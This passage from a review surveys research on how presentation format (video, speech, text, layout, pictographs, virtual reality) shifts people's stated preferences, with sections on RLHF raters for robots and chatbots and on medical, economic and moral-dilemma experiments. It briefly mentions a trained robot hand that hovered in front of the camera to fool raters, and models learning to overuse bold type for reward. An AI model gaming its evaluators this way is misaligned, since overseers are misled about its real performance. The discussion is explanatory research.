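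The number of categories also mattered. In simulations with artificial raters, five or six categories worked better than comparisons for a walking robot, while two or three worked better for a four-legged one. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) let the categories change during training. Early on, when nearly everything the agent does is poor, raters get several grades of poor, which the software later merges into one. This allows raters' standards to change and suits raters who have no fixed standard.

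### Groups of clips and added labels

An interface that shows only two clips leaves out most of the information a rater could use to judge them. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that shows all the sampled clips at once in a circular tree, with similar movements on the same branch. The rater picks two branches, watches the groups side by side, moves or removes clips that don't belong, and chooses the group that comes closer to what they want. Grey lines suggest further comparisons, and coloured lines mark those already made.

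In a simulation study on six robotics tasks, policies trained on group comparisons had returns 69% higher than policies trained on pairs. In a separate evaluation, experts supplied 87% more preferences with Kompatscher and colleagues' group interface than with pairs. Much of this increase arises because one choice between groups counts as many comparisons. An earlier tool by Zhang and colleagues, which compared groups of still images, paired every image in one group with every image in the other. A rater who preferred a group of five images to a group of four therefore supplied 20 comparisons with one answer. If one of the five images showed a near-collision that the rater overlooked, four of those comparisons would reward it. Kompatscher and colleagues use clips and build their training data differently. Their raters can remove an offending clip, but they have to notice it first among several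 videos playing together.

The overview might also change what people ask for. Raters who see the full range of behaviour know how good the best clip is, which gives them a reference that Hsee's students lacked. The way the tool sorts clips also has an influence, because it compares the robot's joint angles and positions over time. If it sorted clips of a delivery robot this way, it might put a clip of the robot passing through an empty doorway in the same branch as one of it brushing past a person there. A rater who compared branches would then be comparing ways of moving, with safe and unsafe clips mixed together in each.

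Lyu and colleagues built an interface that keeps the pairs of clips and adds information to them. This might help because people in their first study overlooked features that didn't stand out and formed their criteria as they went along. One participant first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault because he assumed the robot could not pick it up again. He moved collisions down his list after he saw the robot do so, which means the order of the clips changed his tradeoff.

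The researchers' system therefore starts with pairs that differ in many ways, so that raters learn early what can happen. It measures features such as distance from the table edge, highlights those where a run is far from average, and marks the matching moments in the video. It also tracks raters' attention and tells them how they are doing. In a study, 42 people used either this system or an ordinary one, and each compared 105 pairs. Those using the new system were more consistent, found it easier to settle on criteria and noticed more detail. They took longer but did not find the work significantly more demanding.

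The system changes the labels, the order of pairs and the feedback to raters all at once, so the result does not show which of them helped. Greater consistency also does not mean that the answers came closer to what people want. The software highlights unusual values, whether or not they matter. If it flags one of Robot A's deliveries for passing unusually close to a wall, raters may then penalise closeness to walls quite reliably, although few of them would have listed it as a concern. Their answers would agree with one another, and a reward model would fit them well.

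To detect this, researchers would have to record what each rater saw. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a framework in which every answer depends on a "feedback state", which includes the rater's knowledge and tiredness, the information the interface offered, and the agent's state. The 2017 formula contains only the two clips' predicted rewards, so using it means attributing any influence of the interface to the behaviour.

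### Judging from video and in person

Even with a perfect interface, raters watch the robot on a screen, while its owner will share a room with it. To check how much this matters, Woods and colleagues ran a 2006 pilot study in which people experienced a robot fetching an object and approaching them from different directions, both live and on video. Preferences and opinions in the two settings agreed moderately to strongly. The researchers recommended video for trying out ideas before live trials, not as a replacement for them.

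In a 2011 experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They greeted and cooperated with the robot in both cases, but they gave the physical robot more personal space and were more likely to comply when it made an odd request. People who keep further away from a real robot probably also mind more when it comes close. If so, clips of the delivery robots would make near-collisions seem less serious than they will seem in the corridor, and owners who chose from video would lean towards Robot A.

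The agreement in the approach study does not rule this out. People can rank approach directions the same way on video and in person but feel more strongly about them in one setting, and tradeoff rates depend on that strength. Someone who would give up 1 minute to avoid a near-collision on video and 2 minutes in person would prefer fewer near-collisions in both settings, but would pick Robot A in one and Robot B in the other.

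Interactive simulation falls somewhere between watching a video and meeting a robot in person. Tsoi and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who moved around a simulated robot online seemed to perceive it differently from people who watched videos. One reason may be that people who control their own movement can test whether the robot makes way for them, while viewers see this only if someone in the video happens to test it.

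For cars, the best-known evidence compares what people say they want with what they enjoy as passengers. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues recorded how people drove in a simulator and later had them ride in simulated cars with different driving styles, including their own. People tended to prefer a style significantly more defensive than their own, contrary to a common assumption that they want an autonomous car to drive the way they do. They also preferred the style they believed was their own, although they actually drove more aggressively than that.

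When asked in words, many of these people could sincerely say that the car should drive like them, but an engineer who copied their recorded driving would deliver a car that made them uneasy. They seem to have kept a fairly stable idea of good driving between the question and the ride, but to have been wrong about how they drove themselves. The wording displayed the policy poorly because "like me" referred to driving that each person had misperceived. A passenger's priorities may also differ from a driver's, since a passenger cannot brake, and the experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations. A simulator also carries no danger of a crash, so it may understate how much caution people want from a real car.

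Preferences in the experiment also depended on the driving scenario. A person may like a brisk merge onto a motorway but a timid approach to a junction, and neither "defensive" nor "aggressive" describes both preferences. Raters can express both by judging clips of each scenario, but someone must then choose how many of each to show, and a set with mostly merges could make the same person appear to want a fast car.

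## Studies of raters who judge language-model answers in different formats

A language model is also a policy, because it is a rule for what to write in reply to each message. Companies train chatbots much as Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots, with a reward model fitted to raters' comparisons. But the robots' raters watched videos that someone else had made of the behaviour, while a chatbot's raters read the behaviour itself, including its layout.

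The format therefore depends on both the rating interface and the model. Whoever builds the interface decides whether raters read or hear the answers, whether they see two side by side or one at a time, and whether they give one overall verdict or rate each quality separately (this last choice is a response format, in the terms used earlier). The model determines the answer's length and any lists, headings or bold type. Training can exploit the features the model controls, so if bold type earns more reward, the model will produce more of it. The model can't turn text into speech, but training can still find behaviour that suits a fixed interface, as it did with the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera.

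### Answers read and answers heard

In *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024) compared ratings of the same answers presented as speech and as text. They had GPT-4 answer 80 requests that someone might make to a voice assistant, such as how to start running, and converted the answers to speech. Three people rated each spoken answer from 0 to 2 on six qualities.

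| Average rating | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Only the drops in the last three rows are statistically significant. An answer could score low on length for being too short or too long, and 90% of the low scores were for being too long. The first three ratings were so close to the maximum of 2 that the test could hardly have detected a difference in them.

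The format changed how raters judged particular qualities, but this doesn't establish that it changed their tradeoffs, because they scored each quality separately and never had to give up one for another. Listeners may value information as much as readers do but be unable to hold a long answer in their heads.

Cho and colleagues then collected 20,000 comparisons from people who only listened to the answers, and used them to train two small models. They also tried prompts that asked for speech-friendly answers. These cut GPT-4's answers from 182 words to about 40, and listeners preferred the new answers or called a tie in 88% of comparisons. Only listeners judged the answers, so the study doesn't show whether readers would have preferred the short ones too. Brevity did not explain all of the improvement, since the most successful version of Falcon, one of the small models, wrote slightly longer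 answers than the original, in easier language.

In a follow-up study, *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) randomly assigned people to read or listen to the same pairs of answers to 100 prompts. The 94 people kept in the analysis rated answers on a slider from 1 to 100, and each answer received about nine ratings in each format. Readers and listeners gave the same answer the higher average rating on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce.

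An average of nine ratings is noisy, so some mismatch would occur even if reading and listening were equivalent. Broukhim and colleagues put the reliability of these averages at 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, where 1 is perfect. If both groups had the same underlying preferences, and those preferences followed a bell curve, panels that reliable would pick the same winner about 78% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the reliabilities also reflect differences between prompts, which are irrelevant when comparing two answers to the same prompt. But even a reliability of 0.5 for the gap between two answers would give 67%, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the observed 53% agreement.

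Some prompts produced stronger preferences in audio and others in text. These differences roughly cancelled out, so the average shift did not show that the format mattered. The winner changed for 68% of the prompts that depended on the previous turn of the conversation, compared with 35% of the prompts that stood alone.

Longer answers earned higher ratings in both formats, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers than for listeners (p = 0.045), which looks like a changed tradeoff. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that people are less susceptible to length when they listen. Another possibility, based on the choice model, is that listeners used less of the scale for everything. When listeners declared a winner, their two ratings were 28 points apart on average, compared with 42 for readers. If they did use less of the scale, length would have a smaller effect on their ratings even if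 it mattered as much to them relative to other qualities.

The reasons people wrote down are better evidence that listeners and readers have different priorities. Listeners mentioned "user" and "help" more often than readers did, and "detail" less often. The choice of voice also seems to matter. Listeners and readers differed in how far apart they rated two answers, and in a smaller test with 30 prompts, the most expressive voice reduced that difference by roughly 60%, though the evidence for this was weaker after correction for multiple tests.

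Both groups judged the two answers one after the other, and both rated the second slightly higher, by about 2.6 points. Most studies of written answers avoid this by showing the pair side by side, which is impossible with speech. If Hsee is right about how people judge options one at a time, listeners may also give less weight to qualities that are hard to assess without a comparison, such as completeness. The experiment could not test this because nobody saw the answers side by side.

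### One verdict or two

A rater comparing two answers to "How to become a serial killer" may find one more complete and the other, a refusal, safer. To say which is better overall, the rater has to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, avoided this tradeoff by having raters mark each answer safe or unsafe, then rank the pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, treating the two as unrelated.

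Raters agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Agreement was 61.7% in a separate set of labels that recorded a single overall preference for the same answers. In spot checks, the researchers' approval of the raters' work was at least 90% for the separate judgments and below 80% for the overall preferences.

Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the overall question confuses people, but raters who are not confused would also disagree if they had different priorities. Suppose raters agree 68% of the time when one answer is both safer and more helpful. When the two qualities conflict, raters split evenly between safety and helpfulness, so they agree 50% of the time. If 35% of pairs involve a conflict, overall agreement is 61.7%. Such disagreement reflects the tradeoffs people want, and asking about each quality separately loses that information.

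*Safe RLHF* trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. It then trains the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit, automatically raising the penalty on harm whenever the limit is exceeded. The engineers choose that limit, so raters' answers still determine what counts as helpful or harmful but no longer determine how much helpfulness to give up for less harm.

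The researchers also trained a model on the overall preferences with the ordinary method. It became notably more helpful but improved much less on harmlessness than the model trained on separate labels. Few studies of raters report such a change in the balance between two named qualities. However, the comparison is between trained models, and the training method changed along with the question raters were asked. Raters may have put too little weight on safety when they gave one verdict, or the ordinary method may have made poorer use of the weight they did put on it.

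Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) found evidence for a different conclusion in a larger successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They trained three models on each kind of label and compared each with its untrained version. The figures are the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

| Starting model | Helpfulness, one verdict | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, one verdict | Harmlessness, separate |
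|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.5 |

Separate labels did better on both qualities, and the models trained on single verdicts gained at least as much in harmlessness as in helpfulness. The earlier finding that single verdicts mainly improved helpfulness may therefore be specific to that dataset. Ji and colleagues also changed the training method along with the labels, so it is again unclear which change caused the difference.

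The raters' labels could be more informative than the trained models. If raters compare the same pairs of answers both overall and separately on helpfulness and harm, a researcher can pick out the pairs in which one answer is more helpful and the other less harmful, and count how often raters prefer each one overall. That count measures a stated tradeoff directly, without training a model.

Asking separate questions about helpfulness and harmlessness doesn't fully separate the two qualities either, because the scores depend on how each is defined. Dai and colleagues treat the refusal to advise a would-be serial killer as the safer answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends their method to models that handle images, instructs raters to score a bare refusal 0 for harmlessness unless it offers a useful next step, on the grounds that it contributes nothing helpful. This guideline builds some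 helpfulness into the harmlessness score, so two teams could ask the same question about the same refusal and train models in opposite directions.

### Length and layout in public rankings

The largest body of evidence on length and layout comes from *arenas*, websites where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The sites rank models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Since 2024 several have also offered an adjusted ranking, based on the formula

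P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …).

Each β is a model's strength. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or number of bold phrases, and γ is the weight voters seem to give that feature. Removing the γ terms gives an estimate of how the vote would have gone if both answers had the same style.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the style adjustment on Chatbot Arena, which changed the ranking. Length seemed to be the most influential style feature in that period. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reported this, with layout secondary, and *WorldPM* (2025) reached the same conclusion from a large model of human preferences. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features.

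Newer results are less clear-cut. *RSI Arena* (2026) fitted weights of 0.29 for lists, 0.22 for bold type and 0.17 for length, and found no effect of headers, but it had only 795 votes on ten models. The most thorough analysis, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), covers 137,113 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer exceeds its rival by one standard deviation on a feature. The last column comes from a slightly smaller set of votes.

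| Feature | On its own | Allowing for the other layout features | Allowing also for length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

A 19% increase in the odds turns an even contest into a 54–46 one, and an 11% increase turns it into 53–47. In the fullest model, length had an effect of +8.3%, and varied vocabulary had an effect of +16.8%, larger than that of any layout feature.

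The estimates shrink from left to right because long answers tend to contain more headers, lists and bold type, and the model splits the effect among these features and length. This overlap is probably why the studies disagree about which feature matters most. The studies also measure the features on different scales, so a weight of 0.29 in one arena is not comparable with a percentage in another.

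Even a small advantage on each vote can change a model's rank a lot when other models have similar scores. Adjusting for layout alone dropped one Mistral model from 3rd to 24th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

These studies measure overall preference. On the arena's rating scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, the 19% for bold type is worth about 30 points. That figure compares bold type with everything else voters like about a model, but it doesn't identify a quality, such as accuracy, that voters gave up for it. The adjustment is also purely statistical, and models that use bold type heavily may write better answers in ways the features miss.

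### From a slight preference to a strong habit

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a much larger one. Suppose raters choose the answer with bold type 53% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. A reward model that fits those choices well will give the bold answer a slightly higher score every time. An algorithm that keeps whichever answer scores higher will then always pick the bold one.

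In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed that a small number of training examples can make a reward model favor bold type or lists. They removed every pair with either feature from a dataset of 71,600 comparisons, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had the feature. Adding about 500 such pairs for bold type, 0.7% of the data, raised the reward model's preference for the bold version of an answer from 57.5% to 88%. The same share of pairs for lists raised its preference for the version with lists from 51% to 77.5%. When they used reward models like these to train a language model that already tended to use bold type and lists, it used both even more. This also happened with the reward model trained on the cleaned data, so removing the formatted pairs did not prevent the increase.

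The effect of format on human raters is harder to measure. In nearly 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160, and voters also favoured answers with lists and bold type. GPT-4 showed the same preferences more strongly. It also favoured emojis and links, which Zhang and colleagues found that people did not, except for a slight preference for emojis among French voters. To hold the content constant, the researchers took 200 answers for each feature and made a copy of each with only that feature removed. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76%. Only models judged these pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how format alone affects human raters.

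Asking raters to score specific qualities separately may reduce the influence of layout. In one dataset that GPT-4 labelled, the preferred answers were 36% longer than the others. In another, GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, the software averaged the scores, and the preferred answers were only 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scoring specific qualities directs attention away from format. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so the comparison is at most a hint that the rating interface can limit how much a model gains from its layout.

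In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Zhang and colleagues report that answers with factual errors sometimes rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. At face value, the ratings suggest that raters gave up accuracy for length and polish, but they may also have missed the errors, since a false date is usually harder to see on the page than a grammatical slip. The choice model would treat missed errors as missing information, not a low regard for truth.

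### Layout as part of a good answer

Layout can make an answer more useful, so a rater who prefers a formatted answer may be judging it correctly rather than showing a bias. Someone following a recipe, for example, may be better off with numbered steps. Zilinskas and colleagues point to research on *signalling*, the use of headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials. A 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants found that such cues helped people remember more and apply it better, and reduced the effort they reported.

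Some patterns in the French votes fit this view. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13% when people asked for code and lowered them by 6% when people asked for a piece of writing. Bold type helped most when people wanted advice, raising the odds by 39%, and showed no benefit in translations, where there is little to emphasise. Among answers of below-average length, each additional standard deviation of length had 45% better odds, compared with 6% among long answers, as one would expect if voters want complete answers and short ones are more likely to be incomplete. If voters simply liked bold type or long answers, the effects would not obviously vary in this way, though the requests were sorted into types using keywords that nobody had checked.

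In a statistical model that included only layout features, bold type raised an answer's odds of winning by 30% when people voted after one exchange and by 7% when they voted after several. This pattern supports neither side. Bold type may help people find the main points when they have little else to go on, or hurried voters may be judging by appearance and those who read more may stop doing so. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since people decide for themselves whether to continue a conversation.

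On 27 July 2026, Compar:IA's live site, which adjusts for style by default, ranked GPT-5.3 first with the adjustment and 47th without it. Mistral Medium was 28th with the adjustment and 2nd without. Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusted rankings did not agree better than raw rankings with benchmarks that involve no voting. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with a broad index of capability, compared with 0.70 after adjustment for layout and 0.64 after adjustment for everything. The layout-adjusted ranking was slightly worse on all seven benchmarks they tried, but each difference could be chance.

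These comparisons can show only whether capable models also format more. If clear layout helps people understand an answer, a benchmark that checks a final answer by computer will not measure that benefit. Measuring it would require giving people the same answer with and without its layout, and asking them what they learned as well as which version they liked. Boggess and colleagues compared charts with animations of robot teams and found that people did not always learn more from the version they preferred.

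## Experiments comparing numbers, stories and immersive simulation outside machine learning

Doctors, economists and moral psychologists also have reason to ask whether people's preferences change when the same choice is presented differently. A patient can read how often an operation works or hear from someone for whom it failed. Researchers in these fields have presented the same decision as numbers, stories, pictures or simulated scenes, a comparison the studies of trained agents did not make.

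### Patients' stories beside cure rates

Angina is chest pain caused by a poor blood supply to the heart. It can be treated with bypass surgery, which is a major operation, or balloon angioplasty, which is less invasive but works less often. Several studies use the same scenario, in which bypass cures 75% of patients and angioplasty cures 50%. Someone who picks bypass accepts the harsher treatment for 25 more cures per 100 patients.

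Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, ran two surveys in which people read about these treatments and said which they would choose. Everyone saw the cure rates and short accounts from invented patients. Some people's accounts matched the rates, with more successes than failures for bypass. Others read equal numbers of successes and failures, which made the treatments look equally good. The researchers also varied how they presented the rates, using a plain sentence, a quiz about the tradeoff, a *pictograph* (a drawing of, say, 100 small figures with the cured ones in a different colour), or both the quiz and the pictograph.

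When the rates were given in a sentence, about 40% of people chose bypass if the stories matched the rates, compared with 20% if the stories were evenly balanced. With the pictograph and quiz, the shares were about 40% and 44%, so the mix of stories no longer mattered much. The second survey tested the two aids separately. The quiz made almost no difference (27% chose bypass with it and 28% without), but the pictograph raised the share from 27% to 40%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in a hundred.

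In the terms of the choice model, the stories probably changed how large people thought the difference in cure rates was. If the stories had made people mind surgery more, a pictograph of cure rates would have been unlikely to undo that. The pictograph also doesn't seem to have pushed everyone towards the more effective treatment by making effectiveness vivid, because the share choosing that treatment stayed at about 40% among people whose stories matched the rates.

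However, the pictograph may have cancelled only the effect of a misleading mix of stories. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (2013), a guide for people who write decision aids, describes an earlier study by Ubel in which 58% of those who read no testimonials chose bypass, a larger share than in any group that read some. The highest share in any of Fagerlin's groups was 44%. The samples differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but reading any patients' accounts may make surgery less attractive.

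The same guide describes a vaccination study that suggests why. Stories lowered people's estimates of how likely an adverse event was and raised their estimates of how bad it would be. They also changed people's intentions to get vaccinated, even after the researchers controlled for perceived risk. Highly emotional stories had more effect on perceived risk, but more detailed stories did not. A pictograph of the adverse event rate can therefore address only the effect on perceived likelihood, not the other effects of stories.

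Hulsey and Shaffer (2008), in *Individual Differences in the Impact of Anecdotal Evidence on Medical Treatment Choice*, tested whether stories change how people trade off a treatment's effectiveness against its invasiveness. They gave 134 people statistics, testimonials or both, and asked them to rate how important each quality had been to their choice. These ratings measure stated tradeoffs more directly than a count of which treatment people chose, though people gave them after choosing.

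*When and why do people act on flawed science?* (2021) describes an experiment by Borgida and Nisbett in which recommendations from a handful of students influenced which courses undergraduates planned to take, while average ratings from hundreds of students did not. The explanations it lists include vividness, emotional appeal and a tendency to treat a small sample like a large one. It notes that some researchers dispute the general claim that anecdotes persuade better than statistics.

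Designers of decision aids have looked for ways to keep the stories without the bias. *Do personal stories make patient decision aids more effective?* (2013) reviews experiments with written and video aids. In the written ones, people tended to make the same choice as the storyteller. Pictographs helped to counter this in Fagerlin's surveys, but a table summarising the options did not in a study of two kinds of kidney dialysis. The dialysis study used different stories and a different disease, so a pictograph might not have worked there either. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) reports that anecdotes still have an effect when people also get statistics or a decision aid. Pictographs are therefore promising, but they have only one good set of results behind them and may not work everywhere.

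### A coastline in hectares and from the air

Economists who want to know what a nature reserve is worth to the public often run a *choice experiment*. People choose repeatedly between packages that differ in several features, including price, and the economists work out how much money people would give up for a unit of each other feature. These amounts are tradeoff rates, so the surveys are especially relevant to how display format affects the tradeoffs people state.

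Most choice experiments describe the packages in a table. Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009), in *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, suspected that people can't judge a figure such as "43 hectares of reserve" any better than Hsee's students could judge the number of entries in a music dictionary. They cite an experiment by Hibbard and colleagues in which people asked to find the best health insurance plan from satisfaction ratings chose an inferior one 45% of the time. Adding visual information cut that to 16%. Unlike that task, however, valuing a reserve has no right answer.

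Their own survey concerned 274 hectares of the Norfolk coast in England, which then had 93 hectares of freshwater reserve, 30 hectares of mudflats that flood at high tide, and farmland. Each of 288 students made 16 choices between keeping things as they were and a change that would add £1 to £30 a year to water bills. The change could enlarge or shrink the reserve, to between 0 and 149 hectares, and do the same to the mudflats. One group saw the areas in hectares, another saw a computer-generated flight over the landscape as it would look, and a third saw both. All three groups saw the price as a number.

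| What people saw | Value of a hectare of reserve gained | Value of a hectare lost | Variance of random error in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | £0.22 | £0.93 | 1.94 |
| Flight | £0.15 | £0.49 | 1.46 |
| Both | £0.14 | £0.53 | 1.20 |

People who saw only numbers valued a lost hectare at nearly twice as much as the other groups did (p < 0.001), or about £47 rather than £25 a year for a plan that shrank the reserve by 50 hectares. The differences for gains were too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw the flight also chose more consistently (higher sensitivity in the choice model).

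This is the clearest case in the literature of a display changing a stated tradeoff. The options and response format were the same for every group, and the economists allowed the amount of noise to differ between groups, so noise alone can't explain the change in value. If the flight had changed people's answers only because it left out the numbers, showing both formats should have brought answers back towards those of the group that saw only the table, but it did not. Instead, the people who saw only the table seem to have lacked information. They may not have known what a hectare looks like, and Bateman and colleagues suggest that a loss that sounded large in hectares looked modest from the air.

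They also argue that the flight brought answers closer to people's underlying preferences. Their evidence is that the gap between the value of a loss and the value of a gain narrowed from £0.71 to £0.35, and economists generally regard a wide gap as an anomaly. But the ratio between the two values changed little. A lost hectare counted 4.2 times as much as a gained one for readers, 3.4 times as much for people who saw the flight, and 3.7 times as much for those who saw both. Another possible reading is that the flight reduced the value people placed on hectares in general, relative to money, by something like a third to a half, and that the drop was detectable only where the values were large.

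There are two further reasons for caution about which answer is better. The survey never offered anyone a lower bill, so the value of a lost hectare is inferred from how strongly higher bills and a smaller reserve each put people off. The researchers also fixed the route and height of the flight so that everyone would take about the same time over it. A low pass over the reserve at nesting time might have produced a higher value than a view from altitude. Both formats left out relevant information, such as the creatures that live in the mudflats. Bateman and colleagues attribute the students' dislike of extra mudflats to their not knowing, or not caring, about those creatures.

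Phillips and Marsh (2015), who used a similar survey to study coastal erosion, warn that people who do not understand what they are valuing fall back on simplified rules. A format that improves understanding could therefore change the values people state by changing how they decide, much as a sorted column can push people towards using cutoffs.

### The footbridge on paper and in a headset

In the *footbridge dilemma*, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people who read about it say pushing him would be wrong. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) compared readers with people who faced the dilemma through a virtual reality headset.

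The 20 people with headsets stood on a simulated footbridge behind the man. After half a minute of background noise, a voice told them that a train was coming. Later it told them that they could save the people by pushing the man, that if they were going to push him they should do it now, and that the choice was theirs. They had ten seconds to push with a joystick. Another 20 people read the dilemma along with nine other dilemmas, and had ten seconds to answer each of two questions: whether pushing was morally acceptable and whether they would do it.

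In the headset group, 70% of people pushed the man. Among the readers, 20% called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, 63% of those in headsets pushed him, while 10% of readers called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it.

A gap of 50 points or more is far larger than any other format effect on choices described so far, but the groups differed in task as well as medium, since the readers gave an opinion while the people in headsets had to act. Asking readers "would you do it?" was meant to help with this. It shows that the wording of the question matters little, but the readers still did not have to act. To separate the effects of medium and task, Francis and colleagues would have needed a group that watched the scene in a headset and then only judged it.

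They ruled out the input device as an explanation. In a separate study, 40 people answered written dilemmas with either a joystick or a keyboard, and the device made no difference. The researchers also found that most people who pushed did so before the victims began to shout. They acknowledge that the voice mentioned only saving the five, whereas the written version also stated that the man would die. The voice also suggested pushing and urged people to hurry. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers, report the objection that this prompting made the scene less realistic and meant that the idea of pushing did not come from the participant's own moral reasoning. In the second experiment, the headset group scored much higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, although the researchers had assigned people at random.

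Later experiments found gaps in the same direction, though often smaller. In *Simulating Moral Actions* (2017), Francis, Terbeck and colleagues had people push against a robotic device that resisted them. *Alcohol, empathy, and morality* (2019) compared people given alcohol with people given a placebo. *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* (2021) focused on people's reasons. The table gives the percentage who favoured pushing, using Pucci and Gagliardi's figures for these three studies.

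| Experiment | People | On paper | In virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, students | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, public | 60 | 10% | 63% |
| *Simulating Moral Actions*, first experiment | 40 | 41% | 54% |
| *Alcohol, empathy, and morality*, placebo group | 16 | 25% | 75% |
| *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* | 107 | 31% | 43% |

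The last row has the most people, and if they were split evenly between the groups, chance would produce a gap that size about one time in five. Another team made the deaths that follow from doing nothing easier to see and hear, and people's choices did not change significantly. That result does not support the idea that seeing the victims drives the effect, although the gap was only 13 points with the robotic device, whose users could not see the victims.

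In the 2021 experiment, people in headsets tended to explain their choice by what would happen to the people in the scene, while readers more often mentioned the consequences for themselves (for example, that pushing would be murder). So the two groups may have been weighing different things. If so, it may be because the headset group had to act, rather than because of what they saw.

### Holding the question still while the medium changes

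In 2014, Patil and colleagues gave the same 40 people several dilemmas, in both text and virtual reality, in which they could redirect a trolley towards fewer victims. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, people chose to save the larger number 95% of the time in virtual reality and 76% of the time in text. People who read the dilemmas first often changed their minds in the simulation, while those who began with the simulation tended to make the same choices in text. This comparison still does not separate the effect of the medium from the effect of having to act, but it removes differences between groups of people and shows that an answer given in one format can carry over into another.

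Pucci and Gagliardi also describe an early pilot study in which everyone acted and only the immersiveness of the display changed. People chose the option that saved more lives 89% of the time in a projected room and 67% of the time at a desktop screen. With only 36 participants, the study was too small for these results to be reliable.

Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, ran a larger test with traffic dilemmas. People in a car that could not stop chose which of two obstacles to spare. The obstacles were people of different ages and sexes or, in one study, animals. The task was always the same, but sometimes participants saw a realistic road and sometimes only text and simple symbols on a grey background. The first study had 85 participants, who used either a headset or a desktop. The second had 93, who all used a headset, at two speeds.

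The medium hardly changed what people chose. In every condition, they spared children about 90% of the time, old people about 10% and women about 60%. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that the methods measure very similar things. The one exception was in the second study, where people valued the elderly more in the realistic scene than in the text, perhaps because an old person is harder to discount when seen than when described. The evidence in the first study pointed the same way but was inconclusive.

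These results conflict less with the footbridge experiments than they seem to. Sütfeld and colleagues point out that the footbridge dilemma sets two moral principles against each other, while traffic dilemmas mostly ask people to compare potential victims. The preferences were also so strong that the display could change few choices. When nine in ten people spare the child in every format, even a real shift in how much they value the other person may change very few decisions. The first study by Sütfeld and colleagues found no difference between desktop and headset, but people at a desktop had unlimited time while those in headsets had about four seconds, so the effects of the display and the time limit could have offset each other.

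By contrast, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, had all participants judge without acting. In their first study, about half of 457 professional ethicists read descriptions of ordinary traffic situations and the rest watched video clips. The researchers varied the driver's character (rushing an injured passenger to hospital, for example, or driving drunk), whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether there was a collision. The driver's character strongly and consistently affected how acceptable participants found the driving. The format had mixed effects on how much the three features counted, and the researchers suggest that different formats are better at conveying different kinds of moral information.

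Their result is the more awkward one for anyone who wants to choose a single best format. A sentence can easily convey that a driver is drunk, which is harder to show in a clip of the car from outside, while a collision is easier to show than to describe. If text leads people to give more weight to character and video leads them to give more weight to impact, then the choice of medium partly determines those weights.

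### Choices among policies

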